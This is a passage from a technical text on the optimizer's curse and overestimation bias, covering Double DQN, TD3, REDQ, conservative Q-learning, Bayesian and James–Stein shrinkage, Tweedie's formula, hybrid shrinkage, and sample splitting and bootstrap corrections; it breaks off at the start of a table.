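### Deep networks and Atari games

The deep Q-network (DQN) uses Q-learning to train a neural network whose only input is the screen of an Atari game. To keep the training targets stable, DQN computes them with a target network, an older copy of the network that the program refreshes at intervals. As in ordinary Q-learning, the same network both selects the action in s′ and scores it.

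Before 2015 it was unclear whether overestimation mattered at this scale, especially as the games were almost free of randomness. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) that overestimation doesn't need random rewards. They fitted ten curves to exact values of the same function, leaving out different points for each, and the highest of the ten curves lay above the true function almost everywhere. They also proved that if m actions are equally good, and the errors in their scores sum to zero across the actions and have a mean square of C, the highest score is at least √(C/(m − 1)) too high. This holds wherever the errors come from and whether or not they are independent.

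Double DQN changes one step of DQN by having the current network select the action and the target network evaluate it. DQN overestimated action values in all 49 games tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its value estimates rose enormously while its game scores fell. Double DQN was much more stable. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%, the median result over the 49 games rose from 93.5% with DQN to 114.7% with Double DQN. But the result for Centipede fell from 63% to 21%, and DQN already played Pong optimally despite slight overestimation.

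The target network is an older version of the network whose choices it evaluates, so the two make many of the same errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games, all except Montezuma's Revenge. They trained two value functions that evaluate each other's choices, as van Hasselt originally proposed, and varied how much the two had in common.

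- With two output layers on one shared network, overestimation fell in 42 of the 57 games and play improved in 47. A typical result over all games, measured by the average of the middle half of the outcomes, was 31% better than Double DQN's.
- With only the lower layers shared, overestimation fell further, often turning into underestimation, and the improvement was 32%.
- With two separate networks, underestimation was more common still, and the improvement was only 23%.

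In a smaller test on 11 games, storing separate experience for each value function reduced the scores further. Performance changed little when the value functions shared one network but got much worse when each had its own. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that networks trained on separate data need to generalize better. Making the errors more independent removes more of the bias but can reduce accuracy, and the least biased version did not play best.

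### The minimum of two critics

A robot arm can move its joints by any amount, so a program can't list all its actions and take the maximum of their values. Actor-critic methods instead train a second network, the actor, to output an action that the value function, called the critic, scores highly. The actor learns to choose actions the critic overrates, so overestimation remains even without an explicit maximum. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved this under some conditions and measured clear overestimation in two simulated walking tasks.

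They found that Double DQN's remedy offered little help here. The actor changes slowly, so the current and older critics are too similar to check each other. Two separately trained critics did better but still shared their stored experience and used each other's scores as targets, so some overestimation survived. The method of Fujimoto and colleagues, TD3, takes the lower of the two critics' scores for the actor's next action:

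target = r + γ · min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)).

TD3 also updates the actor less often than the critics and adds a little noise to a′, so that a narrow peak in a critic's scores can't raise the target much. Taking the minimum of the two critics' scores can make the target too low. Fujimoto and colleagues consider this safer than overestimation, because training moves the actor away from actions with low scores, so their errors don't carry into further backups, but moves it toward overestimated ones.

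They tested the parts separately on four simulated bodies, changing only the treatment of the critics. The table gives the average total reward toward the end of training.

| Task | Minimum of two critics (TD3) | No correction | Two critics that evaluate each other | Double DQN's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 | 9,434 | 10,307 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 | 1,774 | 2,156 |
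| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 | 3,100 | 3,117 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 | 2,446 | 1,092 |

Taking the minimum value estimate multiplied the reward almost fivefold in Ant, a four-legged body, but made it slightly lower than with no correction in HalfCheetah.

### Larger ensembles

The minimum of more critics is lower. In Thrun and Schwartz's setting, suppose that M critics with independent errors score each of n equally good actions, and that the program takes the lowest score for each action and then the highest of these. With ε = 1, the result is off by

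1 − 2 · ∏ Mk/(Mk + 1), with k running from 1 to n.

For M = 1 this is their original (n − 1)/(n + 1). For five actions it gives the following values.

| Critics in the minimum | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the highest minimum | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.00 | −0.18 | −0.60 |

Three critics happen to balance the bias here, but the balance depends on the number of actions and on how far apart their true values are. *Maxmin Q-learning* takes the minimum over the whole ensemble, so each added critic lowers the scores further. In *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) introduce REDQ, which trains an ensemble of J = 10 critics but takes the minimum over only two of them, drawn at random for each update. They prove that, if errors are independent with mean zero, the average bias a backup adds depends on the number of critics in the minimum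 and not on J. A larger J reduces the variance of the ensemble's average score, which REDQ uses to train the actor. In practice, all ten critics learn from the same targets, so their errors are not independent.

REDQ makes 20 updates for each step the robot takes, where standard methods make one, in order to learn more from each step. Chen and colleagues measured the average bias of the scores and its spread across states and actions, which they consider just as important. With 20 updates per step, a standard method with two critics performed poorly on the hardest tasks, and its bias fluctuated and was very uneven. Averaging ten critics without taking a minimum made the bias more even. REDQ learned fastest, and for most of training its bias was slightly negative and nearly the same across states and actions. Midway through training, its reward across four tasks was on average 1.4 times that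 of a leading method that learns a model of the environment. By the end, it was 1.1 times as high.

### When overestimation helps

When the agent tries an overestimated action, the resulting reward corrects the action's score. Whether this exploration helps depends on the rewards the agent finds. If the ten actions in state B had an average reward of +0.1 instead of −0.1, going left would be the right choice, and the inflated scores would lead the agent to go left sooner. A few unlucky early tries would not deter it, because at least one of the ten scores would almost certainly be high.

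Nagarajan and colleagues conclude from their own results and earlier work that overestimation can help or harm, depending on the situation. But it is a poor substitute for deliberate exploration. Optimistic exploration methods add a bonus to actions the agent knows little about and withdraw it as evidence comes in. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver point out that overestimation, by contrast, appears only after an update, when an action already has a score that looks well founded. Backups then spread the overestimate to other states, including ones where there is nothing left to learn.

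Pessimistic corrections can discourage exploration, because critics usually disagree most about actions the agent has rarely tried, and taking the minimum of their scores penalizes those actions most. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that TD3 and similar methods still overestimate. It proposes a pessimistic correction that adapts during training and includes a random element, intended to curb overestimation without stifling exploration.

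### Learning from a fixed record

In offline learning, a program learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, such as logs of human drivers or patient treatments, and cannot try actions itself. If an action in state B appears once in the log and happened to give a reward of 2, its score stays near 2 however long the training lasts. If an action doesn't appear at all, the network extrapolates a score for it. A second value function trained on separate data would reveal that the reward of 2 was lucky, but it has no data on the missing action either.

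Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trace the failure to a mismatch in the backup. The network learns only from actions in the record, but the target in step 3 uses the score of an action chosen by the new policy, and training pushes that policy toward the highest scores. The more the policy departs from the recorded behaviour, the more its targets rest on scores that no data have checked. Earlier methods kept the policy close to the record. Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, lowers the scores instead. It minimizes

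κ · (average score of the policy's actions − average score of the recorded actions) + ½ · (average squared difference between score and target),

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. If the program can adjust each score separately, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target − κ · (p/d − 1),

where p is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s and d is that action's share of the record. Suppose the policy takes an action 90% of the time that makes up 10% of the record. Its score drops by 8κ. The alternative, which the policy takes 10% of the time but which makes up the other 90%, gains 0.89κ. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the score falls by about 7.1κ. If the policy behaves exactly as in the record, nothing changes.

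Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough κ, the policy's average score in each recorded state is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. Individual actions can still score too high, especially those common in the record. The basic proof assumes that every action has some chance of appearing in the record. The version they use in practice also penalizes actions that never appear, because it replaces the policy's average score with a smoothed maximum over all actions. They report that CQL often earned two to five times as much reward as earlier offline methods. *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025) applies the same penalty to teams of agents that learn offline.

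The penalty also accumulates through the backups, just as the overestimate did. If every backup subtracts the same amount, the long-run score falls by 1/(1 − γ) times that amount, or 100 times for γ = 0.99. A κ chosen for safety can therefore make good actions look worthless. More data reduce the κ that the guarantee requires, but the theorem does not provide a way to choose κ for a particular dataset.

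*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) tries to reduce this excess pessimism by using several consecutive recorded rewards before relying on a predicted score. This brings the scores closer to the value of the recorded behaviour, which makes the program less likely to stray from it. Kim and Oh report that the method does at least as well as the recorded behaviour and consistently beats offline methods with one-step targets on D4RL, a standard set of tasks. Thrun and Schwartz suggested in 1993 that targets with more real rewards and fewer predicted ones would suffer less from overestimation.

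## Shrinking scores toward a common mean

Reinforcement-learning programs counter overestimation by taking the minimum of several critics or by penalizing unfamiliar actions, and practitioners must tune how much these measures lower the scores. For a single choice among scored candidates, the right amount can be calculated from how much the candidates' true values vary and how noisy the scores are. Anyone who knows both can replace each score with the average true value of candidates with that score. Smith and Winkler proposed this Bayesian adjustment as the remedy for the optimizer's curse.

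### The posterior mean

Take the normal model from before, in which true values have mean m and standard deviation s, and errors have standard deviation e. The distribution of true values is the prior: it describes what to expect of a candidate before seeing its score. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of the true value V, given the score S, is proportional to

exp[−(V − m)² / (2s²)] · exp[−(S − V)² / (2e²)].

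The exponents add up to a quadratic function of V, so the resulting distribution, the posterior, is also normal. Its mean lies where the density peaks. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives (V − m)/s² = (S − V)/e², and solving for V gives the posterior mean

P = m + h(S − m), with h = s² / (s² + e²).

This is the same line we used earlier to predict the winner's true value. With m = 0 and s = 1, a score of 2 shrinks to 1.6 if e = 0.5, to 1.0 if e = 1 and to 0.2 if e = 3.

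Choosing the candidate with the largest posterior mean, and reporting that mean as the forecast, leaves no expected disappointment if the prior is right. For any given list of scores, the rule picks a particular candidate w, and the average true value of that candidate, given those scores, is P(w) by definition. The forecast is therefore right on average for every possible list of scores, and so it is right on average overall:

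E[P(w) − V(w)] = 0.

The proof works for any selection rule that depends only on the scores. None of these rules yields a higher average true value than picking the option with the largest posterior mean. Individual forecasts will still be too high in some cases and too low in others.

### Unequal noise and the standard error

If all scores are equally noisy, h is the same for every candidate, so shrinkage corrects the forecast without changing the candidates' order. If some scores are noisier than others, the order can change. The table uses m = 0 and s = 1 and compares the posterior mean with a common rule of thumb, subtracting one standard error (the standard deviation of the candidate's error) from the score.

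| Candidate | Score | Standard error | Posterior mean | Score minus one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.0 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.48 | −0.7 |
| D | −1.0 | 2.0 | −0.20 | −3.0 |

A scores higher than B, but both rules prefer B. They disagree about C and D. Shrinkage ranks D above C because D's score is so noisy that it provides almost no evidence, which leaves D's expected value close to the prior mean, while C is almost certainly below average. Subtraction puts D last because it penalizes noise even when the score is low.

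Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty can make sense for someone who fears a bad outcome more than they value a good one. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommended investigating the best-looking options most thoroughly, then penalizing the remaining uncertainty in the final choice. But how well subtraction corrects overstatement depends on the number of candidates. With s = e = 1, taking one standard error off the winner's score leaves it 0.27 too low with four candidates, 0.25 too high with sixteen and 0.77 too high with a hundred. The posterior mean is right in all three cases, and its formula does not include the number of candidates.

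Taking the minimum of two critics' scores amounts to subtracting from the score. If the critics' errors are independent and normal, taking the minimum lowers the score by an average of 0.56 of an error standard deviation, whatever the score is.

### Estimating the prior from the scores

The posterior mean's weakness is that it requires a prior. Another commenter on the same essay wrote that it wasn't obvious which prior to use, and a third suspected that the method might only mask old mistakes.

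Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the scores. Across many candidates, the variance of the scores is about s² + e². If e is known, subtracting e² from the observed variance gives an estimate of s², and the average score gives an estimate of m. If the result of the subtraction is negative, the usual estimate of s² is zero, and every score shrinks to the average.

A game from the same discussion illustrates this. Each of ten boxes holds some gold coins and is marked with the number of coins plus the difference between two dice rolls. The first box is marked 50 and has almost no noise. The other nine use twenty-sided dice and are marked 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box marked 60 looks best, but all nine of these noisier boxes contain 45 coins.

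The nine numbers have a variance of 71.5, and the dice account for 66.5 of it. That leaves 5.0 for s², so h is 5.0/71.5 = 0.07. The nine numbers average 48.6, and the estimate for the box marked 60 shrinks to 49.4, which is below 50. The player therefore correctly takes the box marked 50.

This success is mostly luck, because a variance calculated from nine numbers is easily off by 40%. If the estimate of s² had been 35, the score of the box marked 60 would have shrunk only to 52.5, and that box would have been chosen. The estimate is even less reliable for smaller sets. When a chatbot chooses among four answers with s = e = 1, in 32% of cases the four scores vary less than expected from noise alone. The estimate of s² is then zero, and all four answers get the same corrected value.

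### James–Stein estimation

In 1961, James and Stein arrived at nearly the same correction without assuming a prior. Their estimator shrinks scores toward a fixed point m with the weight

1 − (N − 2) · e² / Σ(S(i) − m)².

This connects to empirical Bayes because, if the true values follow the normal prior, the subtracted term has expected value e²/(s² + e²), so the weight is an unbiased estimate of h. If the scores' own average replaces m, N − 2 becomes N − 3.

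With three or more candidates and normal errors, the estimator's expected total squared error is lower than that of the raw scores for every possible set of true values. This generality made the result famous. Efron and Morris recommended the version that replaces negative weights with zero, which also always has lower expected error than the raw scores. In 1975, they applied Stein's rule and its generalizations to baseball batting averages, the prevalence of toxoplasmosis and the accuracy of a chi-square test. In each case the mean squared error was less than half that of the raw averages.

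The guarantee applies to the total error over all candidates, and the error for a single outstanding candidate can increase. It also doesn't ensure a good choice. For the nine boxes, the James–Stein weight is 0.30, more than four times the other estimate. With that weight, the score of the box marked 60 shrinks to 52.0, so the player picks it over the box marked 50. With a thousand boxes, the two weights would be almost identical.

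With few candidates, the prior has to come from elsewhere, such as earlier choices of the same kind. *A default prior for regression coefficients* used 576 results from 50 medical articles and estimated that the standard deviation of true effects was 1.28 times the standard error of a typical estimate. That implies h = 0.62, so a typical published coefficient should shrink by 38%. According to the article, 1.28 is likely too high because researchers tend to leave out variables that showed no effect.

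### Tweedie's formula

Subtracting variances only works if the prior is roughly normal. Suppose half of the candidates are worth 0, half are worth 10, and e = 1. A normal prior with the same mean and variance has m = 5 and s² = 25, so it shrinks a score of 12 to 11.7, even though a candidate with that score is almost certainly worth 10.

Tweedie's formula avoids the need to assume a shape for the prior. Let f(S) be the density of scores over all candidates. It is an average of normal curves, each centred on a possible true value. The slope of a normal curve at S equals its height times (V − S)/e², so averaging over the true values gives

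f′(S) = f(S) · (E[V | S] − S) / e².

Rearranging gives the posterior mean:

E[V | S] = S + e² · f′(S)/f(S).

The right-hand side depends only on the noise and the distribution of scores. If the density of scores falls steeply around S, f′/f is strongly negative and the correction is large. In the two-cluster example, the density falls steeply above 10, so the formula lowers a score of 12 to 10. For a normal prior, the formula reduces to the earlier one for P.

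Robbins first reported the formula in 1956, and Efron studied its merits and limits as a correction for selection in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011). Efron estimates f′/f by sorting the scores into bins, counting them, and fitting a smooth polynomial to the logarithm of the counts. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes the same method in genetics, where the scores are estimated effects of variants across the genome. Hayashi (2025) builds it into a hierarchical model to avoid assuming a distribution for the prior's own parameters. The choice of that distribution can change the results significantly.

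The method needs many scores, and it is least reliable for the highest score, the one that gets selected. The highest bins hold one score or none, so the slope there depends heavily on the polynomial.

In *Selective Inference*, García Rasines presents an example of Efron's in which 5,000 true values come from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The exact correction for high scores is to subtract 1, so a score of 6 should become 5.0. A normal prior with the same mean and variance would shrink it to 3.5. The correction for top scores therefore depends on the shape of the prior's tail. It grows in proportion to the score's lead over the mean if the tail is normal, stays constant if the tail is exponential, and approaches zero as scores rise if the tail is heavier.

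### Dawid's selection paradox

Statisticians disagree about whether a Bayesian needs to correct for selection. Dawid argued in 1994 that a posterior distribution already takes account of all the data, so it is the same whether the statistician chose the candidate in advance or because it scored highest. The proof above also shows that the winner's posterior mean needs no further adjustment. *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's* (Senn, 2008) illustrates this with simulated drug tests in which the true effects have a variance of 1 and the errors a variance of 4, so that h = 0.2. Senn picked one of ten drugs at random in 500 runs and the highest-scoring one in another 500. True effects rose with scores at a rate of 0.19 in the random group and 0.20 among the winners.

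The paradox appears when the prior is vague. If s is very large, h is close to 1 and the posterior mean is almost the raw score. A Bayesian with such a prior therefore reports the winner's score almost uncorrected, which is generally considered a mistake in a non-Bayesian analysis. Dawid attributed the paradox to the standard priors. García Rasines explains that a vague prior is not neutral here because it implies that true values are probably very large compared with the noise, in which case selection would do little harm.

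Senn's explanation is that a fully specified prior amounts to a great deal of knowledge. Someone who is certain of the mean, the variance and the normal shape has in effect already seen an unlimited number of true values, so nine more noisy scores can't add anything. In *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, Senn (2013) drew true values from a known normal distribution and tried to recover its shape. The fit was poor with samples of 10 and 100, and only fair with 1,000. In *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, Senn (2012) estimates that learning such a prior would take dozens, hundreds or perhaps thousands of true effects, which are never available.

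If the prior is uncertain, the other candidates' scores again affect the estimate for the best one. Senn considers drugs from one chemical class whose average effect is unknown. The top drug scores 3, the others average 1, the errors have a variance of 0.5, and the prior for any single drug has mean 0 and variance 1. If the true effects are independent, the top drug's posterior mean is 2. If 90% of the prior variance lies between classes, so that drugs in a class are much alike, Senn's formula gives 1.34 for the best of 100 drugs. If only 10% lies between classes, it gives 2.25. A single drug's score cannot distinguish these cases. The spread of scores within the class would help with a hundred drugs, but with two or three the estimate depends almost entirely on how the prior variance is assumed to be split.

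Dawid's argument also assumes that each candidate has its own true value. García Rasines, following Yekutieli, distinguishes this case from one in which many scores share the same true value. A university that wants to estimate each admitted student's ability from an entrance exam needs only a good prior. If it wants to estimate the average ability at the students' old school, but sees only the marks of those admitted, it must also correct for the missing marks. Senn similarly warns about splitting 200 measurements of one drug into ten groups and reporting the highest group average. Using a reward model to choose among ten different answers is like estimating each admitted student's ability, whereas scoring one answer ten times and keeping the highest score is like reporting Senn's highest group average.

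### Wrong priors and wrong tails

A wrong prior brings the bias back. In the earlier example of sixteen candidates with s = e = 1, the winner scores 2.50 and is worth 1.25 on average. A decision maker who believes s is 2 uses h = 0.8 and forecasts 2.00, which is 0.75 too high. One who believes s is 0.5 uses h = 0.2 and forecasts 0.50, which is 0.75 too low. For a candidate picked at random, either value of h would give forecasts that are right on average, since the assumed mean is correct. The error in s creates a bias only because the winner lies far from the mean. Dawid himself remarked, prompted by Senn's 2013 article, that the conclusions can become enormously more sensitive to the prior when the choice involves optimization.

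García Rasines describes one safeguard, which is to divide the prior density at each true value by the probability that a candidate with that value would be selected. This gives more weight to true values that rarely pass selection, where an uncorrected analysis is least reliable. In his example, the accuracy of 90% intervals then varies much less across true values.

Wrong assumptions about the tails distort the top scores most, and can lead to shrinking them too much or too little. A score is the sum of a true value and an error, and the score alone doesn't show which of the two made it large. If true values have heavy tails and errors are normal, a score of 10 among scores that mostly lie between −3 and 3 probably reflects a high true value, and shrinking it by half is a serious mistake. If the errors have the heavy tails instead, the same score is probably mostly error, as Kwa and colleagues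 proved for extreme scores, and shrinking it by half is far too little.

### Hybrid shrinkage

Online companies usually face the first case. They run thousands of experiments on product changes, most of which have little effect, though a few have a large one. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method built for such experiments at Meta. It sets the prior mean to zero and gives each experiment its own prior variance, λ(i) · τ. The common factor τ comes from past experiments. Averaging over the distribution of the individual factor λ(i) turns the normal prior into a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution.

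To avoid long computations, the method replaces λ(i) with its most probable value, using the observed score in place of the unknown true effect. The prior variance then becomes (S² + τ)/4, and the amount by which a score shrinks is

4e²S / (S² + τ + 4e²).

For large S this goes to zero. The table shows the result for τ = e² = 1.

| Score | After ordinary shrinkage | After hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
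| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 3.24 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 9.62 |

Small effects shrink more than they would under a normal prior with variance τ, and large effects hardly shrink at all. The shortcut only partly corrects a score that is high by luck, because that score widens its own prior.

Mudd and colleagues simulated experiments and kept only those with statistically significant gains. When the normal prior was exactly right, ordinary shrinkage removed the bias completely, and the hybrid method did worse, though still better than the raw estimates. When the true effects had very heavy tails, ordinary shrinkage was less accurate than no correction, and the hybrid method was more accurate than either. The hybrid method also performed better when the average true effect was well above the assumed zero. They also simulated experiments that had to succeed on two correlated measures,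 but considered only one in the analysis. The hybrid method had less bias than ordinary shrinkage when the correlation was strong, but a larger mean squared error.

They then compared the first estimates from 167 real Meta experiments with the results Meta got when it repeated them on new samples. The average absolute error, multiplied by 1,000, was 1.280 for the raw estimates, 1.121 after ordinary shrinkage (12% lower) and 1.012 after hybrid shrinkage (21% lower). Ordinary shrinkage had lowered the winners' estimates too much. A shorter first version of the paper, by Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), also reports the coverage of the 90% intervals, which was 92% for the raw estimates and 91% for both corrections. The raw intervals were already reliable in this sample, so the corrections helped by making the estimates more accurate.

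These results depend on errors with light tails. An experiment's estimate is an average over many users or groups of users (about 940 per experiment in Meta's data), so its error is close to normal and analysts can calculate its standard error. A reward model usually gives one score per answer with no standard error, and its errors may not be normal because the score isn't an average. If the errors had the heavy tail in the table's example instead of the true values, the same formula would estimate a true value of 0.38 for a score of 10 and attribute the rest to error.

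Mudd and colleagues recommend catching some of these failures by simulating new scores from the fitted model and checking whether the real scores would be unusual among them. This can reveal that the scores have heavier tails than the model allows. Finding out whether the true values or the errors cause the heavy tails requires measuring the top candidates again, as Meta did.

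## Correcting the winner's score by splitting and resampling

Meta measured its winners a second time by repeating the experiments on new people. An analyst can often get a second measurement with less effort by holding back part of the original data. If each score is an average of many measurements, the analyst can use some of them to pick the winner and the rest to estimate its value. Unlike shrinkage, this requires no prior.

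### Choosing on one half of the data

Sample splitting has three steps:

1. Divide each candidate's measurements at random into two halves.
2. Average the first half for each candidate and pick the winner, w.
3. Report w's average in the second half as its value.

As with the double estimate in Q-learning, the average overstatement is zero, whatever the number of candidates or the shape of the errors. But the choice and the valuation now each use less data, and *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that improving the choice makes the valuation less precise. In the earlier example of sixteen candidates with s = e = 1, choosing on all the data gives a winner worth 1.25 on average. Choosing on half the data and valuing the winner on the other half gives a winner worth 1.02, with a standard deviation of 1.41 in the valuation error. If 80% of the data go into the choice,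 the winner is worth 1.18, but the standard deviation rises to 2.24.

Berman and colleagues give a formula for the added regret with two candidates. Suppose that the better one leads by D in true value, and that each has n measurements with standard deviation σ. The difference between their averages has standard error τ = σ√(2/n). The worse candidate wins with probability Φ(−D/τ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so the average regret is

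D · Φ(−D/τ).

Choosing on half the data multiplies τ by √2, which raises the regret to

D · Φ(−D/(√2 · τ)).

The uncorrected score is too high by τ · φ(D/τ), where φ is the standard normal density. The table uses 50 measurements per candidate and σ = 1, so τ = 0.2.

| True lead D | Overstatement without correction | Regret, choosing on all the data | Regret, choosing on half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | 0 | 0 |
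| 0.2 | 0.048 | 0.032 | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 0.0035 | 0.0031 | 0.019 |
| 0.8 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 0.0019 |

With a lead of 0.5, splitting removes an overstatement of 0.0035 but raises the regret sixfold. The added regret is 0.016, more than four times the overstatement removed.

### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting uses every measurement for both purposes:

1. Divide the data into halves, as before.
2. Choose on the first half and value that winner on the second.
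3. Choose on the second half and value that winner on the first.
4. Average the two values.

The two halves may pick different winners, in which case the average isn't the value of any one candidate. An analyst can still deploy the candidate that wins on all the data, which adds no regret, and use the cross-fitted average as the forecast. This forecast is a little too low because it estimates the value of winners chosen on half the data. The shortfall, which is the difference between the last two columns of the table, is 0.016 at leads of both 0.2 and 0.5. The uncorrected score is 0.048 too high at a lead of 0.2, but at a lead of 0.5 it is more accurate on average than the cross-fitted average.

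The two values in the average are also correlated. Suppose that two candidates are truly tied, and candidate A wins the first choice because it happens to do very well in the first half. If the second half also favours A, the procedure reads A's value from the first half, where the same luck inflates it. Berman and colleagues calculate a correlation of 1/π, or 0.32, between the two values at an exact tie. The variance of the average is therefore 32% higher than the formula for independent halves gives, so an interval based on that formula is too narrow.

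The data can also be split into more than two parts. Ordinary ten-fold cross-validation uses nine parts to choose a candidate and the tenth to estimate its value, repeating this until each part has been the tenth. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (Van Hasselt, 2013) also studied the reverse, which uses one part to choose and the other nine to estimate. The ordinary version picks better candidates, while the reverse gives steadier estimates. Which one is more accurate depends on the candidates' true values, and Van Hasselt concluded that it is hard to choose well between the two versions without knowing something about those values.

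Van Hasselt wanted to estimate V(b), the best true value among the candidates. Like the double estimate, a split estimate falls short of V(b) by the average regret, and he shows that this error can be larger than the error from taking the highest score. Earlier proofs show that, for normally distributed measurements, no estimator of V(b) is unbiased for every set of true values. This is roughly because the average of any reasonable estimator changes smoothly as the true values change, whereas their maximum has a sharp corner where two candidates tie.

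An estimate that errs downward is still useful for comparing algorithms. If an algorithm's split estimate beats a competitor, that is much better evidence than beating it with the best test result from many tuned versions, which proves little.

Van Hasselt illustrates the two errors with an experiment by Varma and Simon, who tuned a classifier on an artificial problem where its actual error rate was 50%. The best error rate found in tuning was 41.7%, while nested cross-validation, which tunes and evaluates on separate data, gave 54.2%. Varma and Simon attributed the extra 4.2 points to the slightly smaller training sets. Van Hasselt attributes them to the general downward bias in estimated performance. But if every setting has a true error rate of 50%, as it would on pure noise, his theorem implies that this bias is zero, so Varma and Simon's explanation seems more plausible.

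### Bootstrap bias correction

The bootstrap keeps all the data for the choice and estimates the overstatement by simulation:

1. Calculate every candidate's score from all the data, and note the winner's score.
2. For each candidate, draw as many measurements as it has, at random and with replacement. Some measurements will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Average the drawn measurements, find the winner of this resample, and subtract that candidate's original score from its resampled score.
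4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times, and subtract the average difference from the score noted in step 1.

In the simulation, the original scores stand in for the true values, and the resampled scores stand in for the original scores. The average difference therefore estimates the overstatement.

Suppose candidate A has measurements 2 and 6, and candidate B has 1 and 5. A wins with an average score of 4 against B's 3. Drawing two measurements with replacement from each candidate's own data gives A an average of 2, 4 or 6, and B an average of 1, 3 or 5, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 respectively.

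| Resampled A | Resampled B | Probability | Winner | Winner's resampled score minus its original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/16 | A | −2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2/16 | B | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 1/16 | B | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2/16 | A | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 4/16 | A | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 2/16 | B | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1/16 | A | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 2/16 | A | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 1/16 | A | 2 |

The probability-weighted average of the last column is 0.75, so A's corrected value is 4 − 0.75 = 3.25. Estimating the best true value requires a different comparison, between each resample's highest score and the original highest score of 4. That difference averages 0.44, so the estimate is 4 − 0.44 = 3.56. The two corrections differ by 0.31, which is the average regret within the simulation, because B wins with probability 5/16 and its original score is 1 lower than A's.

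(With only two measurements per candidate, the variance of the resampled averages is half of what it should be, so the example shows the arithmetic only. With 50 measurements, the shortfall is 2%.)

The correction changes the winner's estimated score but not which option is chosen, so regret stays the same. It also adds noise. For choosing among classifiers, van Hasselt cites a comparison in which nested cross-validation was typically more accurate than a bootstrap correction.

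### Why the bootstrap fails near ties

When two candidates are truly tied, one almost always scores higher by chance, and the bootstrap treats that lead as real. The leader therefore wins more often in the resamples, and selection inflates the winner's score less there than it does in reality. More data don't solve this, because the noise in the resamples shrinks along with the chance lead, so the lead stays about as large relative to the noise.

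The bootstrap has difficulty at ties because the maximum has a kink there. It is reliable for quantities that respond almost linearly to small errors. When one candidate is far ahead, the maximum responds this way because it is that candidate's score, and positive and negative errors cancel on average. At a tie, the maximum follows whichever candidate has the more positive error, so the errors don't cancel.

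With normal errors, the ordinary bootstrap subtracts τ · φ(g/τ) when the observed lead is g. At an exact tie, g varies around zero with standard deviation τ, so the average correction is τ/(2√π) = 0.28τ. The actual overstatement is 0.40τ, so the correction removes only 71% of it, however many measurements there are. The version of the bootstrap for the best true value removes 41%.

One remedy is the m-out-of-n bootstrap, which draws only m of a candidate's n measurements in each resample. These smaller resamples are noisier by a factor of √(n/m), so a chance lead matters less and the simulated candidates behave almost as if they were tied. The analyst then multiplies the average difference by √(m/n), because the real scores are based on n measurements. In theory, the method works if m grows without limit as n grows, but m/n approaches zero.

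Another remedy is to shrink a small lead to a tie. If the observed lead is below a threshold, the simulation gives both candidates the same true value, halfway between their scores. Otherwise, it uses their original scores. Berman and colleagues set the threshold at 1.1 · √(2 ln ln N) standard errors of the difference, where N here is the number of people in the experiment. For 100 people, the threshold is 1.92 standard errors.

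The table shows the average amount each method subtracts from the winner's score when there are two candidates with normal errors. All figures are in units of τ. The threshold is the one for 100 people, and m is a quarter of n.

| True lead | Actual overstatement | Ordinary bootstrap | m-out-of-n | Shrink to a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
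| 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

Both remedies come close to the right correction at a tie but subtract too much when one candidate is truly ahead by one or two standard errors. A smaller m or a higher threshold would improve the correction in the first row and worsen it in the others. The data aren't enough to choose the setting, because an observed lead of one standard error is unsurprising whether the true lead is zero or two standard errors. Berman and colleagues note that theory gives no guidance on the best m for a given sample. The guarantees for the threshold hold only when the true lead stays fixed as data accumulate, and they fail for leads about as small as the noise.

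### Which correction did best in simulations

Berman and colleagues compared the methods on simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 people in total. They varied the true lead from zero to one standard deviation of the individual outcomes, simulated each setting 20,000 times and drew 200 resamples for each bootstrap correction. The methods they recommend for average error and for regret depend on the lead and the purpose.

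| True lead, in standard deviations | Forecasting the winner's own value | Estimating the best true value | Minimizing regret |
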